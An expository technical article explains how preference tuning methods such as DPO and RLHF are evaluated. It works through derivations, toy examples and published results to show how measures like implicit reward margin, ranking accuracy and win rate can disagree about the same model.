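# How the choice of metric changes conclusions about preference-tuned language models

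## Preference tuning and the measures used to judge it

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a chat model. Developers take a language model that can already write fluent text, and usually follow instructions, and train it further on comparisons. Each comparison has a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another AI system has marked as better. Developers hope the model will then write answers people like more, whether because they are more helpful, safer or better in tone. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists preference tuning as one of three stages that follow a model's initial training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

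Researchers can judge whether preference tuning worked in several ways. They can check whether the model now assigns a higher probability to the better answer in each comparison. They can also have the model write new answers, then have a judge compare them with another model's or have a separate scoring model grade them. The same tuned model can look better on one measure and worse on another, so whether a tuning method seems to work can depend on which measure its developers chose. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports that two of the most common measures rose together early in tuning but later moved in opposite directions.

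### Preference pairs, reward models and the KL penalty

Preference tuning uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ (the "winner") and a rejected response $y_l$ (the "loser"). Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, for instance, holds about 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses, one of which a human preferred. Lambert notes that many newer datasets are synthetic, with a strong language model doing the rating. The label normally records which response won but not by how much. According to Chen and colleagues, most datasets use a single rater or publish only the raters' combined verdict.

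Supervised fine-tuning comes before preference tuning and teaches the model to reproduce good example answers token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Developers then keep one frozen copy of the resulting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and continue training another copy, the policy $\pi_\theta$. "Policy" is a reinforcement learning term that here means the model viewed as a probability distribution over answers, so $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is tiny for anything longer than a few words. Researchers therefore work with the natural logarithms of probabilities, measured in nats. A decrease of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

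To get from verdicts to numbers, the field relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons. It gives every answer a hidden score $r$ and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities.

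Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in a separate network. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described three steps. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by hired labelers. Labelers then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the team trained an explicit reward model on every pair from each ranking. The reward model was a language model with its last layer replaced so that it output one number for a prompt and an answer. In the third step, the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO shifted the policy towards high-scoring answers.

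The third step carries a risk. A reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from, and a policy that chases its score hard enough can end up writing things that score well and read badly. This is over-optimisation. To hold it back, RLHF charges the policy for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

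The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}$ stands for an average over answers sampled from the policy. The KL divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized.

### How DPO finds a reward inside the policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* by solving the penalised objective analytically. Lambert writes out the short derivation line by line.

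Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's own answers, so they merge into one. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution, which takes the reference model and scales each answer up or down according to its reward:

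$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is just the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition the quantity to minimise equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*}) - \log Z(x)$. The second part does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is zero when $\pi = \pi^{*}$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

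$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^{*}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ is hopeless in practice, since the sum runs over every possible answer to the prompt. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the two answers in a preference pair share a prompt. Subtract the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's and $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. It cancels. The Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference, so DPO can put the policy under training in the place of $\pi^{*}$ and fit it to the verdicts directly. What is left of the reward once the constant has gone is the implicit reward:

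$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$ over all pairs. The implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ is positive if tuning has made an answer more probable and negative if it has made the answer less probable. Before the first training step, the reward is zero for every answer because the policy and the reference model are still identical.

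### Measures taken on fixed pairs

A made-up pair of responses illustrates what each measure captures. Suppose the chosen response is 60 tokens long and the rejected one is 40. The reference model gives them log-probabilities of −120 and −100 nats. After tuning, the policy gives them −126 and −112. The value of $\beta$ is 0.1.

The **implicit reward margin** is $\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$, and **implicit reward accuracy** is the share of pairs with a positive margin. If the chosen response has an implicit reward of −0.6 and the rejected one −1.2, the margin is 0.6 and the pair counts as correct. The margin requires four log-probabilities, two from the trained model and two from the reference model, though the reference model's can be computed once and stored. The DPO loss is a function of this margin, so on training pairs the margin tracks how well the optimisation is going,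 and on held-out pairs it tracks how far that progress generalises.

The **log-probability margin**, $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, leaves out the reference model. Here, tuning raised it from −20 to −14 nats, but the policy still assigns a much higher probability to the rejected response.

**Ranking accuracy** depends only on the sign of the difference between the two responses' probabilities. Chen and colleagues define it as the share of pairs in which $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \ge \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, so the example counts as an error. They consider it more important in practice than implicit reward accuracy because users get text sampled from the policy, not from a ratio of two models. However, they use it to study what training does and do not recommend it as a measure of quality.

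Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than one, so a long answer tends to rank below a short one whatever its quality. Length normalisation divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. The chosen response then gets −2.1 nats per token and the rejected one −2.8, which ranks them correctly. Chen and colleagues report both versions but question the practical meaning of the per-token one, because it is unclear how anyone would sample text from a length-normalised distribution. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) instead use the per-token log-probability, multiplied by $\beta$, as the training reward in *SimPO*, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model. Their reason is that average log-probability is roughly what guides a model when it generates text.

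The last measure in this group, the **change in the chosen response's log-probability**, $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$, does not depend on the rejected response. In the example it is −6 nats, so the preferred answer is about 400 times less probable than before tuning. Researchers call such a fall likelihood displacement when the preference loss improves at the same time.

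The same pair therefore counts as a success by implicit reward and per-token ranking, but as a failure by summed ranking and the chosen response's own probability, even though all the calculations are correct.

### Measures taken on the model's own answers

The measures described so far are off-policy, meaning they use the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed set of answers. For on-policy measures, the model first generates its own answers.

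The **win rate** is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{judge prefers } y_i \text{ to } b_i\big], \qquad y_i \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)$$

where $b_i$ is the baseline's answer to the $i$-th prompt and the bracket counts one for a win and zero for a loss. The figure therefore depends on the prompts, the baseline, the judge and the sampling settings. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. Their baseline was the reference summaries for a summarisation task and the dataset's own chosen responses for dialogue, and they repeated the test at several sampling temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is. The InstructGPT team relied mainly on human labelers' preferences. On AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark of 805 questions, GPT-4 Turbo supplies both the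 baseline answers and the verdicts, while Arena-Hard sets 500 technical problems against an older GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 also publishes a length-controlled win rate, a statistical adjustment for judges that favour long answers.

The **reward-model score** is the average number that an explicit reward model $r_\phi$ gives the policy's answers, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r_\phi(x,y)]$. It needs no baseline, but its zero point is arbitrary because training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores. The InstructGPT team shifted the scale so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. A score is informative only when compared with another score from the same reward model on the same prompts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, for example, the team picked its final supervised model by reward-model score on validation prompts.

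Researchers often compare the reward-model score with the KL divergence to see how much reward a method achieves at a given distance from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues did this in a toy task where the true reward was known. The KL divergence is an on-policy quantity equal to the policy's average implicit reward on its own answers, divided by $\beta$.

| Measure | Text it uses | Relative to | What has to run |
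|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward margin and accuracy | Off-policy: both answers in a pair | Reference model | Policy and reference model |
| Log-probability margin | Off-policy: both answers in a pair | Neither | Policy |
| Ranking accuracy, summed or per token | Off-policy: both answers in a pair | Neither | Policy |
| Change in the chosen response's log-probability | Off-policy: the chosen response | Reference model | Policy and reference model |
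| Win rate | On-policy | Baseline's answers | Policy as writer, plus a judge |
| Reward-model score | On-policy | Neither | Policy as writer, plus a reward model |
| KL divergence | On-policy | Reference model | Policy as writer, plus the reference model |

Preference data can fall between on-policy and off-policy. For some experiments, Meng and colleagues had the starting model write five answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and worst as a preference pair. These pairs are close to what the policy would write at the start of training, but they become more off-policy as training changes the policy and the pairs stay the same.

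### What researchers report

These measures are in everyday use. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of a widely available training library, logs the implicit reward margin, the implicit reward accuracy and the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses by default. Thinking Machines' *DPO guide* lists accuracy and margin among its key metrics. In the guide's sample printout, the chosen and rejected rewards differ by about 0.021, but the margin shown is 0.002. The example sets $\beta$ to 0.1, so the program has probably multiplied by $\beta$ twice. This doesn't affect the accuracy, because the margin's sign stays the same, but it means the margin can't usefully be compared with another program's.

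Research papers mix the two families of measures. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) present a version of DPO that lets the strength of preferences vary between comparisons. They test it on 425 held-out examples from each of three datasets and report win rates and length-controlled win rates, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. They also report a log-probability margin, computed from the policy alone, as a deterministic check on alignment. They argue that a win rate varies with sampling and with the judge, whereas the margin is computed directly from human-labelled pairs. This also lets them break the margin down by the annotators' age or education. They cite SimPO for the measure, but SimPO's score divides by length, and their description of the margin does not mention that step. The margin does not measure the quality of the model's own writing, and Imai and colleagues concede that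 it cannot fully replace human judgment of that quality.

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), who propose *AMaPO*, another variant of DPO, rely more heavily on fixed pairs. They accept that the final goal is text people prefer, but they call the win rate costly and poorly suited to following a model through training. They therefore use ranking accuracy as their main measure, though they also report win rates at the end. Their formal definition of ranking accuracy compares summed probabilities, while AMaPO trains on a per-token score. They treat the two as agreeing in sign for the vast majority of DPO-style methods, which is safe when both answers are equally long. With a chosen response of 60 tokens and a rejected one of 40, as in the example above, the per-token score can be positive while the summed ranking is wrong.

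## Mathematical analysis: when the measures can disagree

The measures on fixed pairs all come from the same four log-probabilities, so we can work out arithmetically which of them can disagree. In our example pair, the chosen response has 200 tokens, the rejected response has 100, and $\beta$ is 0.1. This difference in length is realistic, since Chen and colleagues note that chosen responses are usually longer.

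| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −240 | −110 | −130 |
| Log-probability, tuned policy | −250 | −140 | −110 |
| Implicit reward | −1.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 |
| Per token, reference model | −1.20 | −1.10 | −0.10 |
| Per token, tuned policy | −1.25 | −1.40 | +0.15 |

The implicit reward margin is +2.0, so tuning worked by this measure. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that margin means an 88% chance that a rater prefers the chosen response. Tuning also corrected the ranking by per-token log-probability, but not the ranking by summed log-probability, where the rejected response is still ahead, now by 110 nats. The chosen response's log-probability fell by 10 nats, so the policy is about 22,000 times less likely to write it than the reference model was.

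For a given reference model, the implicit reward margin determines the log-probability margin. Dividing 2.0 by $\beta$ gives an improvement of 20 nats, which raises the margin from the reference model's −130 to −110. But the implicit reward margin doesn't determine the per-token ranking or the chosen response's own probability. Another policy that assigned the two responses log-probabilities of −200 and −90 would have the same margin, loss and wrong summed ranking, but its chosen response would have gained 40 nats over the reference and its per-token ranking would be wrong (−1.00 against −0.90).

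Adding or subtracting the same number of nats from both responses' log-probabilities leaves the DPO loss unchanged but changes the shorter response's per-token log-probability more. If both responses fell 30 nats below their reference values, the per-token ranking would become correct (−1.35 against −1.40), but the implicit reward margin would be zero. A policy can therefore improve on per-token ranking without learning anything about which response raters prefer.

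### How low the loss must go

Chen and colleagues worked out how far the DPO loss on a pair has to fall before the summed ranking comes right. Let $c$ be the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected response, $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$, and let $\delta_\theta$ be the policy's log-probability margin. The loss on the pair is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\delta_\theta + c)\big)$$

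The ranking is correct when $\delta_\theta$ is zero or more. Since the loss falls steadily as $\delta_\theta$ rises, setting $\delta_\theta$ to zero gives the threshold. This is their Theorem 4.1: the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

In the example, $c$ is 130, so $\beta c$ is 13 and the loss must fall to about 0.0000023 to correct the ranking. Tuning has reduced the loss from 0.693, the value for any pair before training, to 0.127. This is a drop of about 82%, but the ranking is still wrong.

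The rest is much harder to remove. Each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the implicit reward margin. This weight is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.12 at a margin of 2, and 0.0000023 at a margin of 13, where the ranking would flip. Other pairs will dominate training long before the margin gets that large.

For pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly, $c$ is zero or negative and the threshold is at least 0.693, so the ranking stays correct as long as the loss doesn't rise above its starting value. A model can therefore have decent ranking accuracy after DPO mostly because it had decent accuracy before.

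Length accounts for most of the difficulty in the example. If both responses had 100 tokens and the same per-token scores under the reference model, $c$ would be 10 and the threshold would be 0.313, so the current loss of 0.127 would be low enough. Chen and colleagues also found that the hardest pairs to correct were substantially longer than the easy ones.

They proved a similar result for identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that targets a fixed improvement of $1/(2\tau)$ nats over the reference model instead of an ever larger one. If the reference model favours the rejected response by more than that amount, a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the target is 5 nats, so a policy with zero IPO loss would leave the example pair at −125.

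### What perfect training would produce

The threshold might suggest that DPO would rank every pair correctly if only training went on long enough. Chen and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 shows otherwise. Let $\alpha$ be the share of raters who prefer the chosen response, and assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy is flexible enough to fit them. The ideal policy under either DPO or RLHF then satisfies

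$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula holds because the ideal policy predicts the raters' verdicts at their true rate, so its implicit reward margin equals the log-odds of those verdicts, $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. Dividing this margin by $\beta$ gives the change in nats from the reference model.

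If 90% of raters prefer the chosen response in the example, the log-odds are 2.2 and the change is 22 nats. The ideal policy ends at −108, so it still ranks the pair wrongly. To reverse the ranking, raters would have to favour the chosen response by about 442,000 to one. If 88% of them prefer it, the ideal margin is 2.0, which the tuned policy has already reached. In that case, the wrong ranking doesn't indicate poor training, because the objective penalises movement away from the reference model and this is the best trade-off it allows. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the same 90% agreement would move the pair by 220 nats and the ranking would be correct, so ranking accuracy depends partly on a training setting even at the optimum.

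Treating a dataset's single label for a pair as unanimous agreement sets $\alpha$ to 1 and makes the ideal ratio infinite. Chen and colleagues warn against this because one rater's choice is a poor estimate of what all raters would choose. Released models rank far fewer pairs correctly than the formula allows, so imperfect training matters too.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same algebra. They claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if, for every pair,

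$$c < \frac{r^{*}(x,y_w) - r^{*}(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

where $r^{*}$ is the true reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model this is the condition for the ideal policy in Theorem 3.1 to rank the pair correctly. When it fails, Yang and colleagues argue, RLHF settles on a policy that favours the rejected response while DPO keeps pushing the chosen one up. They also describe a region in which a policy has improved on the reference model but still ranks the pair wrongly, which is where the example pair sits.

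The "if and only if" claim fails because the two halves of the proof assume different kinds of data. The proof of sufficiency uses raters' true proportions, which the RLHF optimum predicts correctly. The proof of necessity raises the chosen response's probability slightly above its value at the RLHF optimum and finds a lower DPO loss, which works only if every label favours the chosen response. With such one-sided labels, the same step lowers the loss even when the condition holds. If the labels instead match the true proportions, the RLHF optimum minimises the DPO loss whether or not the condition holds. In the example with 88% agreement, the expected loss is 0.37 at a margin of 2 and 1.55 at a margin of 13, so increasing the margin until the ranking flips would make the loss much higher. The condition does identify the pairs that the shared optimum gets wrong, but whether the two methods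 share an optimum depends on the labels and on how flexible the policy is.

Yang and colleagues also found that the condition failed on 45.5% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta$ at 0.1. The reference model's log-probability margins had a standard deviation of 46.69 nats, while the reward term on the right-hand side averaged only 0.20 nats. But at this $\beta$, 0.20 nats corresponds to a reward gap of 0.02, at which raters would prefer the chosen response only 50.5% of the time. Either the raters' preferences were nearly random or the reward scores weren't on the scale that the Bradley-Terry model requires. If raters preferred the chosen response 90% of the time, the reward term would be about 22 nats and fewer pairs would fail.

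In a further test, they worsened the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. From these starting points, DPO reached length-controlled win rates of 15% to 18% on AlpacaEval 2, while their method, constrained preference optimization, reached 24% to 28%. Their method adds a margin to the DPO loss that the policy has to exceed. These results are good evidence that the margin helps, but weaker evidence that correct rankings are the reason, because a simpler fix that also pushes the policy towards correct rankings performed worse than the full method. That fix treats every wrongly ranked reference pair as a tie. From the ordinary reference model, it reached 23.9%, against 34.0% for the full method.

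### Answers outside the pair

The example so far has only two answers, but a model can write a vast number of others. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers. A (good) and B (bad) form the preference pair, while C (bad) and D (good) do not appear in the data. The table shows the reference model and two policies that DPO might produce.

| Answer | Reference model | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
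| A (chosen, good) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| B (rejected, bad) | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| C (not in the data, bad) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| D (not in the data, good) | 0.50 | 0.345 | 0.635 |
| Total for good answers | 0.60 | 0.395 | 0.785 |

Both policies make A ten times as probable as B, so they have the same implicit reward margin, $\beta \log 10 \approx 0.23$, and the same DPO loss. Both also rank the pair correctly.

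Suppose a judge compares each policy's answers with the reference model's, always prefers a good answer to a bad one, and otherwise calls a tie. Policy P wins when it writes a good answer and the reference model writes a bad one, which happens 15.8% of the time. The two tie 47.9% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win gives P a win rate of about 40%, so tuning has made the model worse. Policy Q's win rate is 59%. No measure computed from the margin on this pair could distinguish P from Q.

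The pair compares A with B but doesn't connect either of them to C or D. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out that preference data usually don't single out one reward function. Many rewards for C and D fit the data equally well, and each has its own ideal policy. Similarly, in Yang and colleagues' analysis, agreement on pairs extends to the whole policy only if the comparisons for each prompt form a connected network. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) applies the point to good answers missing from the data, such as D. The DPO loss contains no direct signal to make them more probable.

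Some evidence suggests that probability does leave the pair during training. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses and found that it declined gradually under DPO. It also declines for policy P, from 0.20 to 0.055. Since a model's probabilities must add up to one, the total probability of other responses must have risen. We can't tell from this measurement whether those responses were good or bad, and some could have been close rewordings of the chosen response.

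RLHF partly guards against this because its KL penalty is averaged over the policy's own answers. Policy P is 0.24 nats from the reference model and policy Q is 0.10, so RLHF would penalise P more for its shift towards C. DPO's loss depends only on answers in the data, so it includes no such penalty. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) argued on these grounds that PPO's solutions are a proper subset of DPO's. In a small synthetic test, DPO made some answers missing from the data more probable than they were under the reference model, while PPO kept their probabilities low.

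*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) re-examined that test and disputed the explanation. The reward model used with PPO had also overrated unseen answers, so PPO's advantage came from staying close to the reference model while learning the policy. The paper also proved that an unseen answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability under DPO. That proof does not cover the four-answer case, where C starts at 0.30, or real language models, which give every answer at least a tiny probability.

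Collecting comparisons for all four answers would help but might not be enough, because a language model's parameters are shared across answers, so raising one answer's probability can lower another's. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) constructs a case with three answers whose true rewards are 2 (best), 1 (middling) and 0 (worst). The policy starts with equal probabilities for all three and has a single adjustable parameter, which makes the middling answer more probable and the best one less probable. Almost all the comparisons are between the middling and worst answers.

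DPO fits those comparisons by increasing the parameter. With $\beta$ at 10, a parameter value of 0.1 exactly reproduces the true reward gap between the middling and worst answers. But the best answer's probability falls from 33.3% to 30.1%, and the average reward drops from 1.00 to 0.97. This happens even with unlimited preference data generated by the true rewards. RLHF with the true reward can't lower the average this way, because keeping the reference model is always an option and incurs no KL penalty. A one-parameter policy is far simpler than a language model, so the example proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

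### The argument for win rate

In the four-answer case, the pair measures fail because they give no weight to C and D, which make up almost 95% of policy P's output. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, generalize this idea into a result about which measures respect preference data. They impose two conditions on any function that scores a model given a set of prompts, a source of preferences and a baseline.

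**Preference-consistency** applies when there is only one prompt, the model always gives the same answer, and the baseline always gives a different one. The score must then be $h(p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a rater prefers the model's answer and $h$ is some strictly increasing function. **Prevalence-consistency** applies to mixtures. If a model answers like one model 70% of the time and like another 30% of the time, its score must be 70% of the first model's score plus 30% of the second's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of baselines.

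The proof builds up from the simplest case. Any distribution over a discrete set of answers is a mixture of models that each write one fixed answer, and prompts and baselines break down in the same way. Prevalence-consistency says how to add the pieces together and preference-consistency gives the value of each piece. The only possible result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \text{baseline}}\Big[h\big(P(y \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

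Zhang and Ranganath call this the $h$-win rate. When $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, the $h$-win rate is the ordinary win rate. When $h$ converts the probability to log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, it equals the average reward of the model's answers minus the average reward of the baseline's. An accurate reward-model score is therefore also a kind of win rate. Ranking accuracy and implicit reward accuracy are not, because they weight answers by their frequency in a dataset.

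The result rules out treating a pair measure as a direct measure of how well the model writes. A measure that fails the conditions can still be useful as a predictor, as ranking accuracy was for win rate early in Chen and colleagues' training runs.

It also leads to a test for training objectives, which Zhang and Ranganath call win rate-correspondence. An objective passes if every improvement in it also improves the $h$-win rate. DPO fails because it uses a fixed dataset, as policy P illustrates. They show that it would still fail with fresh answers from the current policy and exact preference probabilities. In their example, raters prefer the first of three answers to the second 90% of the time, and the second to the third 60% of the time. The initial model produces the three answers with probabilities 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40.

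| Tuned model's probabilities | DPO loss | Win rate against the initial model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.59 | 69% | 0.87 |
| 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 | 0.64 | 70% | 0.86 |

The model in the top row has the lower loss, but its win rate is slightly lower and it has moved slightly further from the initial model. The differences are small, but one counterexample is enough to show that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that developers should choose among saved versions of a DPO model by win rate instead of loss.

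### How much depends on the baseline, the judge and h

The proof narrows the choice to a family of measures. It leaves open the baseline, the judge and the function $h$, which can change the conclusion. But Zhang and Ranganath show that if the Bradley-Terry model holds, a policy that always writes an answer with the highest reward is best for every baseline and every increasing $h$.

Real comparisons involve imperfect models, however, and for these the measures can disagree. Suppose a steady model always writes answers with reward 0, while an erratic model writes answers with reward +3 half the time and −3 the other half. Against a weak baseline whose answers all have reward −3, the steady model wins 95% of comparisons and the erratic one 75%. Against a strong baseline whose answers all have reward +3, the steady model wins 5% and the erratic one 25%. If $h$ is the log-odds, the two models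 tie against both baselines. The judge follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so these disagreements don't come from bias or noise.

Zhang and Ranganath also tried different choices of $h$ as training objectives for Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, with one type of preference model and $\beta$ at 0.1, training on the plain win rate gave a final win rate of 66% and training on log-odds gave 49%. With $\beta$ at 1, the plain win rate gave 43% and log-odds gave 69%. No choice was consistently best, and the reduction in a run's training loss predicted its final win rate better than the choice of $h$ did.

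Actual judges don't follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges for inconsistent verdicts on three models' answers to AlpacaEval questions, such as preferring the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4% to 8% of questions, depending on the models, and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%. GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistency was highest when the three models were about equally good, as they often are when a developer compares tuning methods.

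Although GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, averaged over all questions, contained no such cycles among the 20 models, the models' order still changed with the baseline. Xu and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent judging, but the example of the steady and erratic models shows that averaging can produce the same effect even when the judging is consistent. The remedy Xu and colleagues used, which works for either cause, was to compare every model with every other and combine the results with a Bradley-Terry fit. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%.

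Human votes also depart from the model, especially when the two systems are closely related. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. When people chose between two versions of the same model, the log-odds of their votes were 1.37 times as large as the models' overall scores implied, so a predicted 70% win rate would become 76%. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of one model generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. In one pair that differed in size, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

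The likely reason is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so those details decide the vote. Related models also tied more often, and the estimate for versions of one model fell to 1.21 when Bakshi and colleagues included every tie. The order of the leaderboard barely changed. But a tuned model and its reference model are about as closely related as two models can be, so a win rate between them probably looks more decisive than their results against a third model would suggest. Comparing the sizes of the two figures directly could therefore mislead a developer.

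The choice of judge can matter more than any of the factors above. Suppose a different judge wrongly rates C as a good answer in the four-answer case. Policy P's win rate against the reference model would rise from 40% to 55% even though its answers stayed the same. The $h$-win rate reflects whatever preferences the judge has, including a preference for length or for confident errors.

Zhang and Ranganath limit their claim to evaluation based on preference data alone, which excludes some things developers care about. For example, raters may not know whether an answer is true. Prevalence-consistency also requires a plain average over answers and prompts, which rules out measures of variety or worst-case behaviour. If a model writes a dangerous answer once in 10,000 times, replacing that answer with a perfect one can raise its ordinary win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. A developer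 worried about such answers has to test for them separately.

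## Surveys of released models: one model, several scores

The loss threshold derived above implies that DPO will leave many pairs in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues checked whether this holds in released models. They took more than a dozen open-weight models, mostly with about 7 billion parameters, and computed the probability each one gives to the answers in six preference datasets, sampling up to 1,000 examples from each dataset. Four of the models had been preference-tuned: Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B with DPO, and Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT with RLHF. All the models date from early 2024 or before.

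The table gives ranking accuracy in percent on three of the datasets, first by summed log-probability and then by log-probability per token. Random guessing would score 50. The three datasets are the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset; Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which infers preferences from Reddit votes; and AlpacaFarm's validation set, which has several human ratings for every pair.

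| Model | Anthropic helpfulness (test) | SHP (test) | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.0 / 49.9 | 23.9 / 40.6 | 40.2 / 50.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, before DPO | 46.2 / 49.5 | 23.5 / 43.9 | 41.5 / 54.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, after DPO | 46.5 / 50.9 | 23.4 / 42.5 | 42.1 / 54.3 |
| Tulu-2-7B, before DPO | 46.7 / 51.8 | 23.4 / 44.4 | 41.9 / 53.2 |
| Tulu-2-7B, after DPO | 46.1 / 51.4 | 23.4 / 45.3 | 42.1 / 53.4 |
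| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 46.2 / 52.0 | 23.1 / 43.9 | 40.2 / 53.4 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 46.7 / 52.5 | 24.2 / 44.1 | 39.1 / 55.6 |

None of the tuned models reaches 60% on any of these sets. DPO changed the scores of Zephyr and Tulu by at most 1.4 points, and sometimes lowered them. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that predates chat tuning, scores about the same as Llama-2-7B-Chat when the log-probabilities are summed, even though it is a much worse assistant.

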